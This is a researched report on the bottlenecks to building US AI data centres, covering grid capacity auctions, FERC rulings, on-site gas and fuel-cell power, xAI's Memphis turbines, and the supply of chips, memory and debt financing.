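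FERC largely accepted the backstop plan in September but suspended it for five months to settle points including who would pay. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), bidding under the amended version opens on 1 March 2027 and PJM announces the results on 10 May. Sellers could get contracts of up to 15 years, which would give a new plant a more secure income than a price that changes every year. The results will come less than 13 months before the delivery year begins, so a plant not already under construction by then is unlikely to help in the first summer of that delivery year.

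The next regular auction, for the year starting June 2029, is due on 9 December 2026. Consumer advocates from Maryland and four other states have asked FERC to postpone it and hold a separate auction for data centres, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). They argue that households could pay for capacity for data centres that developers never build. PJM replied that a delay would disrupt the market and that uncertainty about data centres is no different from the other uncertainties in its forecasts. The swing from 6,800 to 630 MW weakens that reply, since few other parts of a two-year forecast move so far in a few months. Even so, if PJM left out data centres that do open, it would buy too little capacity.

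### A 24-month building and a 36-month connection

A project that has permission and enough generation still needs electrical equipment. High-power transformers can take as long as five years to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware. A substation also needs switchgear, the circuit breakers and switches that isolate a faulty line, and the utility can't turn on the power until both are installed.

Suppose a developer starts building a 1 GW campus in January 2027, requests a grid connection the same day, and finishes the campus in 24 months. The connection takes between 36 and 84 months. The short case could be a year of studies and two years of construction, and the long case two years of studies followed by the five-year wait for a transformer.

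| | 36-month connection | 84-month connection |
|---|---|---|
| Building finished | January 2029 | January 2029 |
| Full grid power | January 2030 | January 2034 |
| Time without full grid power | 12 months | 60 months |

The developer can shorten the wait by starting earlier. Filing the request a year before construction starts closes the gap in the 36-month case, which is one reason developers apply before they have customers. In the 84-month case, ordering the transformer with the request rather than after the agreement saves two years, but the developer risks owning a very expensive transformer with no place to install it.

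The wait for a grid connection also affects when to buy chips. If $30 billion of servers last five years, each month they sit without power wastes $500 million of their value. A developer who expects a long delay would do better to order later and get more efficient hardware, or to generate power on site until the connection is ready.

*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50–60% of data centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules developers are counting on. Tom's Hardware cites a projection that close to half of the US data centres planned for 2026 will be delayed or cancelled. Neither figure separates power from other causes, such as late chips or lost financing.

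### Reforms to the queue for power plants

The most widespread reform is the cluster study, in which an operator models many projects together. The projects share the cost of any large upgrade that would benefit them all, whereas previously the project that triggered the upgrade had to pay for it. One withdrawal also changes the results less, so fewer projects need a restudy. Many operators now also require larger deposits and proof that the developer has land. Works in Progress considers these changes sensible but notes that the backlog has kept growing.

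Several operators have added fast tracks for selected plants. In June 2026 FERC approved PJM's fast track, which will consider up to ten requests a year for two years. Howland (2026), in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*, reports that each project must be at least 250 MW and able to start within three years. Twenty projects of the minimum size would add 5 GW, less than the original shortfall for 2028, and most would not start until 2028 or later.

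Works in Progress proposes going further by letting developers in the ordinary queue bid for a limited number of places in a faster study. It argues that developers know things an official scoring system can't capture, such as whether neighbours are likely to object, and will bid less for doubtful projects. But a bid reflects what a quick connection is worth to the developer, which may differ from what the plant is worth to the grid. A solar farm with a generous sales contract could outbid a gas plant that would do more to help meet evening peak demand. The operators have not adopted an auction of this kind.

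Texas lets plants connect before the utility has finished the network upgrades if they agree to reduce output when lines are full. This approach, which ERCOT calls "connect and manage", is a large part of why projects get through its queue faster than any other operator's. Other organised US grids offer something similar, but developers choose the slower, guaranteed service for 87% of the capacity they propose, because a plant without it can't collect capacity payments. Texas has no such payments and relies instead on very high energy prices during shortages. Copying the Texas rule elsewhere would add energy quickly but little firm capacity, since operators might have to turn the new plants down when power is scarce.

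### Reforms for data centres

PJM has used "connect and manage" to mean something different: data centres connect early and agree to cut their use when power is short. Its plan would have curtailed large consumers that did not bring matching new generation. On 9 October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC had also rejected the market monitor's complaint, so PJM has neither a queue to hold data centres back nor a general rule for curtailing those that arrive without new supply.

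The US also has no national rule yet for connecting large consumers to the transmission system. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider reforming how they connect, and FERC promised to act by the end of June 2026. On 18 June it issued separate orders to the regional grid operators it regulates, requiring each to justify its current rules or change them. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that this route tends to involve less litigation than a single national rule. It also means that the rules will differ by region and come at different times. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested that the new procedures cover new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site, which would include nearly any large AI data centre.

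Progress is further along for data centres built beside a power plant. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to create new transmission services for them, including an interim one for customers willing to accept interruptions until the upgrades are finished. FERC approved some of the terms in June 2026, but none of the services was fully settled, according to Holland & Knight (2026). FERC had already accepted rules from the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for part of the central United States, in January 2026. Those rules cover connecting very large consumers and the plants that will serve them, as Climate Solutions Law reports.

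### Is the shortage national or local?

Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but has difficulty getting it to them. Grids are built to meet demand in a few peak hours a year. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity was unused half the time.

This is convincing for most hours of the year. Many places that couldn't supply a customer with full power at all hours would have room for a data centre that could draw less from the grid on the worst days. The argument is weaker for firm capacity. PJM's shortfall covers its whole region of 67 million people, and the July auction was able to buy only 1,041 MW from outside it. Spare plants further away are of little use without lines to bring their power in. Within PJM, delays to new transmission have reduced how much power parts of the region, including Virginia's data centre corridor, can import from the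 rest. But if the Jefferies estimate is right, PJM's shortage for 2028 is small, and waits for wires and permission will hold up more data centres that year than a lack of plants.

Comparing growth rates can make the national power supply look tighter than it is. Arshad reports a calculation by the insurance broker Howden that power to data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000, while US grid capacity has grown by 2%. But data centres took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth amounts to about 1% of the grid, half of what the grid adds in a year. If both rates continued, data centres' demand would start growing by more each year than grid capacity around 2030. Firm capacity would tighten earlier, because other customers' demand is also growing and much of the new capacity is solar.

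BloombergNEF calculates that even if developers matched the record of connecting 7.1 GW in a year every year to 2035, and also built on-site gas plants, supply would fall 19 GW short of the 194 GW it expects data centres to need. Ten years at the record rate would connect 71 GW, so existing data centres and on-site gas would have to account for about 104 GW of the 175 GW supplied. The shortfall is only 10% of a demand forecast based mostly on proposals, so a modest cut to the forecast would erase it. The 7.1 GW record is firmer evidence than the forecast because it measures what utilities have connected.

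## Getting power to a data centre sooner

If a data centre will be finished years before its grid connection is ready, the developer can generate power on site, buy it from a nuclear plant, or accept a connection that the grid operator may interrupt. Natural gas accounts for over 80% of the on-site capacity that US developers have announced, according to Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026). Many developers use gas generators to run the site until the grid connection is ready, then keep them as backup. Others plan to stay off the grid permanently.

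### The options compared

The table draws on Rabobank, the IEA report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), and the research firm SemiAnalysis's *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025).

| Option | Time from order to power | Cost per MWh | Reliability | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 3–7 years | About $11 less for fuel than small turbines | Each available 85–95% of the year | Long backlog; one failure removes a lot of power |
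| Small gas turbines | 1–3 years in late 2025; weeks if rented | $100–165 | Same, but each failure matters less | Air permits, gas supply, backlog |
| Gas engines | 1–2 years | $100–165 | Good with hundreds of units | Constant maintenance, air permits |
| Fuel cells | From about 90 days | Roughly $10–20 more than engines | Unproven at a gigawatt | Price, production capacity |
| Solar with batteries | 1.5–3 years | $53–73 for the panels, plus batteries | 99.2% at one small site | Land, long cloudy spells |
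| Nuclear | About 3 years for a restart; 2030 or later for small new reactors | No commercial US price yet for small reactors | Steady output day and night | Few plants to restart; new designs unproven |
| Interruptible grid connection | Before grid upgrades are complete | $60–95, plus backup | Grid average of 99.93%, less the agreed cuts | Needs spare room on the grid at most hours |

The fuel cell and solar costs are rough calculations that spread the purchase price over ten years without interest. Fuel cells use less gas than engines but cost more, at $3,000–4,000 per kilowatt compared with $1,700–2,000. The solar figure assumes panels average a quarter of their rated output, so supplying a steady 1 GW takes 4 GW of panels.

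Large turbines are the most efficient gas plants because they usually run in a combined cycle, in which the hot exhaust boils water to drive a second turbine. Assembling a large turbine can take two years after delivery. Many small turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator, and crews can install them in two to four weeks. But turbine manufacturers have a long backlog. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, another SemiAnalysis study, Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026) put the first open delivery slots after 2030. Developers have therefore turned to piston engines like those in trucks and ships, which need fewer exotic alloys than turbines do.

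A fuel cell combines oxygen with hydrogen from natural gas without burning the gas. It emits carbon dioxide but very little of the nitrogen oxides that cause smog, so air permits are easier to get. The 90-day figure comes from Oracle, a customer. Bloom Energy, which has nearly all the orders, expected to be able to make only 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026. The cells need replacing every five or six years.

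The developer Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a small data centre in Nevada on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months. At that rate, the data centre would be without power for about 70 hours a year, compared with six hours for the average US grid.

Nuclear power will add little before 2030. Microsoft has agreed to buy about 835 MW from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner aims to restart in 2027. Technology companies and reactor developers have announced 45 GW of small reactors for data centres, but Rabobank expects less than 2 GW of them in the United States before 2033. Amazon's contract for up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant will supply data centres sooner, but from existing reactors.

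### Why on-site gas needs spare plant

Data centre operators typically aim to have power for at least 99.999% of the year, which allows about five minutes without it. A single gas turbine is available for only 85–95% of the year because of breakdowns and maintenance. The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant needs 1.3–1.7 GW of capacity for every 1 GW of demand.

A simple probability calculation gives much the same range. Twenty 50 MW turbines add up to 1 GW, but if each is available 95% of the time, all twenty are available only 36% of the time (0.95 to the twentieth power). With 26 turbines (1.3 GW), the site can lose six at once and would be short of power for about two hours a year, which is better than the average US grid. If each turbine were available only 85% of the time, the site would need 32 (1.6 GW) to beat the grid. Bigger units also need more spare capacity.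 With 200 MW turbines at 95% availability, the site needs five to carry the load and three spares (1.6 GW in total).

This calculation assumes that turbines fail independently. A problem with the only gas pipeline would stop them all, so Spencer and Singh suggest turbines that can also burn liquid fuel stored on site, or separate diesel generators.

Actual designs vary in how much spare capacity they include. Pandey and colleagues describe a 200 MW site with 26 engines of 11 MW each, which is 43% more than its demand. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computing equipment, but most of the difference goes to cooling on hot days, and only 10–17% is spare capacity. The campus has more than 500 engines, so the share out of service at any moment hardly varies and a smaller margin is enough. Training runs can also tolerate more interruptions than a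 service with users waiting.

Spare generating capacity makes the power more expensive. At $2,000 per kilowatt, an extra half a gigawatt costs $1 billion. Spread over ten years at 80% load, that adds about $14 per megawatt-hour before interest. Rabobank puts on-site gas at $100–165 per MWh and grid power for data centres at $90–95. Spencer and Singh estimate $180–220 when each turbine is available 85% of the time. They also assume that the data centre uses 70% of its maximum demand on average, against 75–90% in Rabobank's estimate, which spreads the cost of the plant over fewer megawatt-hours. Developers who pay the premium expect that idle chips would cost them more.

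### Load swings and batteries

The GPUs in a training run start and stop calculating together, so their power demand jumps. Spencer and Singh cite a block of one AI data centre that went from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A small turbine that is already running can raise its output by about half its capacity per minute, so a 30 MW turbine would need about 96 seconds to add the same 24 MW.

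A battery can cover the gap because its electronics respond almost instantly. It would supply nearly 24 MW at first and less as the turbine caught up, for a total of about 0.32 MWh. When demand drops, the battery absorbs the excess while the turbine reduces its output. The battery therefore needs a high power rating but little stored energy. Capacitors handle swings lasting a few milliseconds, which would wear out batteries. Operators can also hold demand steady by running useless calculations on GPUs, but this wastes electricity.

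Without a buffer, the swings can damage the generators. At Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI, demand jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second. Holbrook and colleagues report that such swings wear out turbine shafts, and that xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries in response. Deep drops in demand also increase pollution, because modern turbines burn cleanly only above about half their rated output.

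At an off-grid site that runs only on solar panels, batteries or fuel cells, circuit breakers may fail to trip during a short circuit. Breakers detect a short circuit by the surge of current it causes. Engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their normal current during a short circuit, but their electronics limit batteries and solar panels to about 1.2–2 times. The usual remedy is a synchronous condenser, a large spinning machine that supplies the extra current.

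Spencer and Singh expect battery capacity at data centres, excluding the short-duration batteries in uninterruptible power supplies, to grow from about 5 GW to 20–25 GW by 2030. The batteries counted here typically store two to four hours of output, so they can also keep a site running through a brief cut in grid power.

### Accepting interruptions

With an interruptible or "non-firm" connection, a data centre avoids the wait for grid upgrades by agreeing to cut its demand when power is short. According to New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings affecting*, a summary of the IEA's work, the site can do this by running its own batteries or generators, using less cooling, or postponing computing work or moving it elsewhere. Postponing or moving work is the hardest, partly because customers may control what the chips are doing. A site with no backup that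 had to shut down for 50 hours a year would lose 0.6% of its computing time.

The connection can also be smaller than the site's demand. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW data centre with 1,200 MW of its own generators and a grid connection limited to 250 MW. At full load the site must produce at least 750 MW itself, but it can lose several generators without shutting down, and the utility needs to have capacity for only a quarter of its demand.

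Texas has gone furthest in setting terms for data centres that share a power plant with the grid. By May 2026 its regulators had approved two such arrangements, including one between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data centre in Freestone County. When ERCOT, the grid operator, orders it, the data centre has 30 minutes to cut its demand or switch to backup, and the plant must return its full output to the grid. The developer avoids building a power plant but still needs backup for emergencies.

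### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

In 2024 xAI chose an empty Electrolux factory in South Memphis for Colossus 1 because a new building could have taken up to two years. The first mobile generators arrived in June 2024 and the first group of chips had power in September, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy data firm Cleanview. The site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines, according to Works in Progress.

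xAI also sped up the grid connection by building two substations itself, at $24 million each. It took 97 days instead of the utility's usual 12–18 months, according to the newsletter article *The Factory That Changed Everything*. By May 2025 the site was receiving 150 MW from the grid, and Cleanview concluded from satellite images that this later rose to 300 MW.

The company had applied for an air permit for 15 permanent turbines in early 2025. Four months later, the Southern Environmental Law Center flew over the site and found 35 turbines, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. The law centre threatened to sue, the county approved the 15 permanent turbines, and the temporary ones were removed. Twelve turbines remained in May 2026.

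For its next site, Colossus 2, xAI put the data centre in Memphis and the power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi let turbines on trailers run for up to 12 months without an air permit. The company began installing them on 1 August 2025 and soon had 27, with a capacity of 495 MW, according to a legal notice from the environmental law group Earthjustice. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines and about 1.2 GW. State regulators counted 46 temporary turbines in May, 60 in June and 69 in July, when their capacity was about 1,775 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put the site's computing equipment at 946 MW that summer, or about 1.3 GW with cooling. The turbines' capacity therefore exceeded the site's demand by about a third, which is within the IEA's range.

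The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, arguing that dozens of turbines running together are a single power plant and need a permit under the Clean Air Act. It estimated that 33 of them could emit 2,508 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, ten times the level at which a gas plant of this type normally needs a full federal review. The alleged total has since risen to more than 5,000 tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Both figures are the plaintiffs' estimates of potential emissions, and actual emissions depend on how much the turbines run.

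Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form ozone, and the American Lung Association already gave the county an F for ozone. Residents also complain of constant noise. One family's monitors recorded fine-particle levels above the federal daily standard about a third of the time, but could not show how much of the pollution came from the plant.

On 30 July, just before the oldest turbines reached their 12-month limit, Mississippi agreed to let 13 of them run until the end of the year because the permanent plant was late. The newest can stay until July 2027. The US Justice Department sided with xAI in the NAACP's pollution case, arguing that shutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten national security. In October the judge rejected the department's attempt to end the case (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). The department then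 filed its own claim against the NAACP (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

On 30 October the judge also denied a request to dismiss the suit from the company, by then part of Musk's SpaceX. She ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling weakens the case for running trailer-mounted turbines without a permit, though it does not decide whether the company broke the law. Other developers may no longer be able to count on a year of power without a permit.

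### Orders, forecasts and running plants

By September 2026, SemiAnalysis had counted 75 GW of firm orders for on-site power equipment at AI data centres, about 20 GW of them from the second quarter. But Holbrook and colleagues expected on-site power to run only about 3 GW of US computing equipment by the end of the year. The IEA projects 15–27 GW of on-site gas generation worldwide by 2030. Rabobank cites an S&P Global forecast of 22–32 GW of on-site generation of all kinds.

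The gap is partly because the 75 GW is the capacity of the generators, including spares, while the 3 GW is computing equipment alone. At the Shackelford County ratio, 75 GW of generators would run about 46 GW of computing equipment. The IEA's 15–27 GW is also generator capacity, enough for 9–20 GW of data centre demand.

Timing explains most of the rest. Manufacturers will deliver the 75 GW over several years, and developers then have to build the plants. In February 2026, the IEA checked satellite images of sites with 50 GW of planned on-site capacity. Construction had not begun on 75% of that capacity, and only about 5% was complete or nearly complete. The IEA made its projection before many of the latest orders were placed. It also found that only about 10% of the 54 GW of gas turbines ordered in the United States in 2025 were meant to power data centres directly, but SemiAnalysis counts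 engines and fuel cells as well as turbines.

If the IEA is right, at most about a third of the equipment on order in September 2026 will be running by 2030. That looks low for binding orders. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site capacity to at least double every year for several years, which would make it enough for 24 GW of computing equipment by the end of 2029, more than the IEA's highest figure for 2030. But a binding order only commits someone to buy a machine, and some buyers have no site for it. Delivery slots from failed projects have become valuable enough to resell, in one case for 16% above the original price.

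Turbine makers are unlikely to clear the backlog quickly. GE Vernova had a backlog of 83 GW at the end of 2025 and plans to make 24 GW of turbines a year, so filling existing orders alone would take about three and a half years. Data centres are only part of the cause, since buyers outside the United States placed nearly 60% of the world's orders in 2025. Manufacturers are also wary of expanding. GE shipped over 60 GW in 2001, just before demand collapsed, and between 2017 and 2022 its output fell below 10 GW a year.

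Four Western companies make most of the blades, which need special nickel alloys and small amounts of yttrium, a rare earth under Chinese export control. Engine makers are expanding faster. INNIO, which makes the engines for Shackelford County, plans to expand from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030.

### How on-site projects fail

A developer with generators can still lack gas, permits, electrical equipment or workers. On-site plants need transformers and switchgear, so they face the same wait for that equipment as grid connections. Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in New Mexico for OpenAI, had problems with both its air permit and its pipeline.

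Federal law generally requires a full review of a simple gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of any major pollutant a year. The review can add years. Even a plant with good pollution controls, emitting 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, would reach 250 tons at about 259 MW if it ran all year. A gigawatt site must be much cleaner, run less, or go through the review.

Jupiter's developer split its turbines into two plants and asked for emission limits just below 250 tons. One plant could have emitted 521 tons at full output, but the developer promised to keep it to 248.9. State regulators considered that too close to 250 tons to enforce, so the developer lowered both limits to 245 tons. After about 7,155 public comments, the state agreed to hold a hearing. The developer withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.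 In August the state's Supreme Court halted the new permit process, and in September the court refused to let the process resume.

The fuel cells also need gas. Jupiter's pipeline was due on 15 August 2026 but had no approved route by then. The pipeline company now aims for February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May, but not enough for the full 2.45 GW until mid-2028, so installing the fuel cells quickly will not help much.

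Permits and gas contracts also help show which announced projects are serious, though permits are weaker evidence because they can be quick and cheap to get. A proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas got a standard permit in under a month for $900. The Nexus Hubbard campus applied for an air permit for 5,230 MW of generators but has contracted enough gas for only about 750 MW.

A running plant needs constant maintenance. A 2 GW system with 500 engines, each serviced every 2,000 hours, needs about 2,200 services a year, or 42 a week. Many engines also need major work on their cylinder heads after about two and a half years of continuous running. Mechanics and electricians are already scarce, and a site with too few of them will have more engines out of service than its design allowed for.

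### Rules that make developers bring power

Some states now require data centre developers to bring their own power. Delaware became the first in August 2026, as Arshad reports. At the federal level, the White House introduced a pledge in March 2026 for AI companies to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need and to pay for related grid upgrades, but the pledge is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism. xAI signed it.

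Such rules are meant to protect other customers from higher bills and shortages. They also make it harder for a developer to open before its power plant is ready, because it may not be allowed to use spare grid capacity in the meantime. A rule that requires the plant to be on site would add more to the turbine backlog than one that accepts new plants anywhere on the same grid. The IEA estimates that 10 GW of data centres supplied entirely on site would need 13–17 GW of gas plant. On a grid with PJM's 20% target margin, 12 GW would be enough, because customers share the spare plants.

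## Testing whether power, chips, money or consent sets the pace

When several inputs are scarce, idle equipment can help show which one is the binding constraint. Unused chips suggest a shortage of power, and empty racks in a powered building suggest a shortage of chips. Another test is how much a developer would pay to get an input sooner. Waiting times are also a clue, because the scarcest input often has the longest backlog of orders.

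All of these can mislead. Companies rarely disclose how many chips they have in storage. A high price shows that a buyer is desperate, but if factories can't make more, the purchase only takes the item from another buyer. A long wait does little harm to a developer who ordered early or can use a substitute.

The table compares the waits. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS with data up to early 2025, gives the figure for Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University, gives the transformer figure and puts the transformer wait before the AI boom at 24–30 months.

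| Input | Wait | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection in Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | On-site power, or another region |
| Large gas turbine | 3–7 years | Small turbines, engines or fuel cells |
| High-power transformer | 4–5 years | Ordering before the grid agreement |
| Gigawatt-scale building | 2 years or less in fast cases | Renting space elsewhere |
| Accelerators | Ordered 6–24 months ahead | Older or rented chips |
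| High-bandwidth memory | Scarce until at least the end of 2027 | None for the leading accelerators |

Developers can work around a late turbine or grid connection but not a shortage of memory, even though electrical equipment looks scarcest on waiting times alone.

### Epoch AI's argument that power is a smaller problem

In December 2025 four researchers at Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky gave the main reasons in the group's July 2026 guide. Energy costs little compared with computing hardware, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. Supply can then grow to meet demand through gas, solar and grid capacity left unused outside peak hours.

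The claim about cost can be checked for a 1 GW site, which uses about 7 TWh a year at 80% load. By Rabobank's figures, on-site gas costs $5–75 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, so it would add about $35–525 million to the site's annual bill. The chips cost about $35 billion, roughly what investors agreed to lend for just over a gigawatt of Google's accelerators (TPUs) for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). At most, the extra cost of gas each year is 1.5% of the cost of the chips.

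If the chips last five years, they cost $7 billion a year, or about $1,000 for every megawatt-hour the site uses. Grid power at $90–95 per megawatt-hour adds less than a tenth to this cost.

Delay costs far more than expensive power. Each month that $35 billion of chips sit idle wastes about $580 million, more than the largest power premium adds in a year. Paying that premium for all five years would cost an extra $2.6 billion, which would still be worth it if on-site power let the site open five months earlier. The saving is smaller for a developer who can still postpone the chip order.

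Critics of the argument mostly accept that developers will pay. CSIS, for example, points out that xAI rented generators in Memphis at a much higher unit cost than that of a large grid-connected plant. But they doubt that money can produce enough power in time. CSIS called electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity and wrote that the big cloud companies could not get enough power for the chips they already had. That would pass the test of idle chips, but it describes early 2025, and CSIS did not say how many chips lacked power.

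CSIS's main evidence is its estimate that US firm capacity has not grown since 2010 and may have fallen, although nameplate capacity has grown by 172 GW. CSIS applied the credits that PJM gives each type of plant, and the firm total did not rise because wind (credited at 34%) and solar (13%) had replaced coal (84%). CSIS concluded that the country has effectively no spare capacity, and that each new gigawatt of data centre demand needs a new gigawatt of firm capacity in the same region.

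Ostrovsky answers that the grid could take another 76 GW if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of shutting down for 22 hours a year. CFR, a foreign policy think tank, cites a Duke University report estimating that the grid has room for roughly 100 GW of new data centres without new plants or lines. Both figures depend on data centres using less power in the busiest hours, which are the hours CSIS counts. Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

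### How fast supply can grow

CSIS's own figures suggest that generation can grow quickly. US developers installed over 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005 and a record 30 GW of solar in 2024. They also had more gas plants in development for 2030, totaling nearly 30 GW by the EIA's count and over 70 GW by S&P's broader count.

Keeping old coal plants open also helps, because a utility that closes one has to replace its firm capacity before it can use new plants for data centres. In 2023 analysts expected 70–100 GW of coal to close by 2035, and many of those closures are now on hold. The delays will help only temporarily, since 70% of the coal fleet is at least 40 years old.

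Epoch AI's argument is weakest for gas in the short run. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, and manufacturers were already behind. An AI company that pays more for a turbine therefore mostly moves ahead of another buyer. AI computing could keep growing while utilities and factories wait longer for their own plants, so the argument is more useful for forecasting AI growth than the condition of the grid.

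A single site could also outgrow its power supply. The largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, and Ostrovsky expects that training a leading model could need 10 GW by 2030. Companies could spread training over several sites linked by fibre-optic cable. In October 2025 Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

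Some company leaders are more pessimistic. MacroMicro, a market research site, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that AI will not reach its next stage without a breakthrough in energy technology. It also quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that low energy costs and looser regulation will help China beat the United States. Huang's point about energy costs is hard to reconcile with the figures above, because even a large difference in electricity prices is small compared with the price of Nvidia's chips. Altman's statement is a forecast about later years, when demand may be several times higher.

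### What happened at the building sites

Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less. Its researchers used satellite images, permits and company statements to date three events at each site: the start of land clearing, the first sign of power use and the moment the site passes 1 GW.

This method leaves out any wait before construction, so a developer who waited four years for a grid connection and then built for two would count as a two-year case. The Epoch AI data also cover only some of the biggest US campuses, whose owners had the money to build fast and could choose places with power. Some of the dates are projections. The result shows how fast construction can go when power is available, not how fast an ordinary developer can get power.

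Nearly half of the 12 GW of data centre capacity planned in the United States for 2026 also faces delay or cancellation, which NYU DRI blames on a lack of electrical equipment. The utility AEP Ohio, it adds, stopped connecting new data centres because its grid could not take the load. But if the other half opens on time, the year will still add about 6 GW, close to the one-year record of 7.1 GW. Spending on data centre construction was also running at nearly four times the previous year's pace. The shortfall is large partly because the plans were so ambitious.

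Most of OpenAI's Stargate programme is still to be built. By April 2026 it had 0.3 GW running in Abilene, Texas, and six more US sites under construction. Epoch AI projected that it would exceed 9 GW by 2029.

### Chips and memory

Chip buyers have behaved as if they will have power for the chips they buy. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. In the third quarter, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them, 65% more than in the second. If power were the only binding constraint, chips would pile up and customers would cut their orders. But buyers order ahead to keep their place in the queue, so some of these chips may still be going to sites without power.

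Memory is the tightest part of the chip supply. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory appeared within about six months, according to the IEA, and it affects both how models run and how many accelerators factories can finish.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, the chips have to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, has about 500 gigabytes of weights in the version Epoch AI studied. One of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes at least 0.87 milliseconds. Each reading can serve hundreds of users, but the rack also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation. These records grow with the length of the conversation, and AI agents have very long conversations.

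Epoch AI estimated that all the latest-generation Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for very long ones. It estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Capacity was therefore ample for ordinary chat but possibly too small for agents. Demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, so the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple each year.

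Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, partly because it doesn't know how big the models in use are. The capacity to run agents has since grown somewhat faster than that. It rose 4.6-fold in a year, according to the Epoch AI list, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold.

AI companies already ration compute. An expert in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains that they limit how much subscribers can use and send easy questions to smaller models. This is weak evidence on whether power or chips are the limit, because a company short of either would do the same.

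Evidence from 2026 suggests that chips and memory are at least as scarce as power across the industry. But power still often determines when a particular site opens, and it strongly influences where companies build.

### Borrowing enough money

The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected that figure to rise by a further 75% in 2026. The agency considers data centre investment too large for companies to pay for alone, so the pace of building will depend on what investors expect AI to earn.

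Anthropic is a useful test because it started building when it was much smaller. When it announced a $50 billion programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme. The lenders financed the chips through a separate company that buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the possible loss on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion in chip debt. The largest part of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such protection, is repaid last and pays 8.5%.

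Developers borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct buildings for 1.43 GW of computing capacity at five sites, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Fluidstack will rent the buildings and lease the space to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack can't pay.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit for the leading AI companies. The evidence is good for 2026, but it comes from one company, and suppliers that profit from the same project had to guarantee most of the loans. If AI revenue stopped growing, lenders and guarantors would probably both pull back.

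Interest rates also matter more than electricity prices. A rise of 1.5 percentage points on $35 billion costs $525 million a year, as much as the most expensive on-site power.

The Information goes further, calling capital the primary bottleneck. It cites Huang's estimate that a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion and a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of data centre demand in 2030. Multiplying the two gives up to $7.8 trillion, although part of that capacity already exists. The article introduces a discussion with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, specialist cloud companies that have less of their own money to spend than Google or Microsoft.

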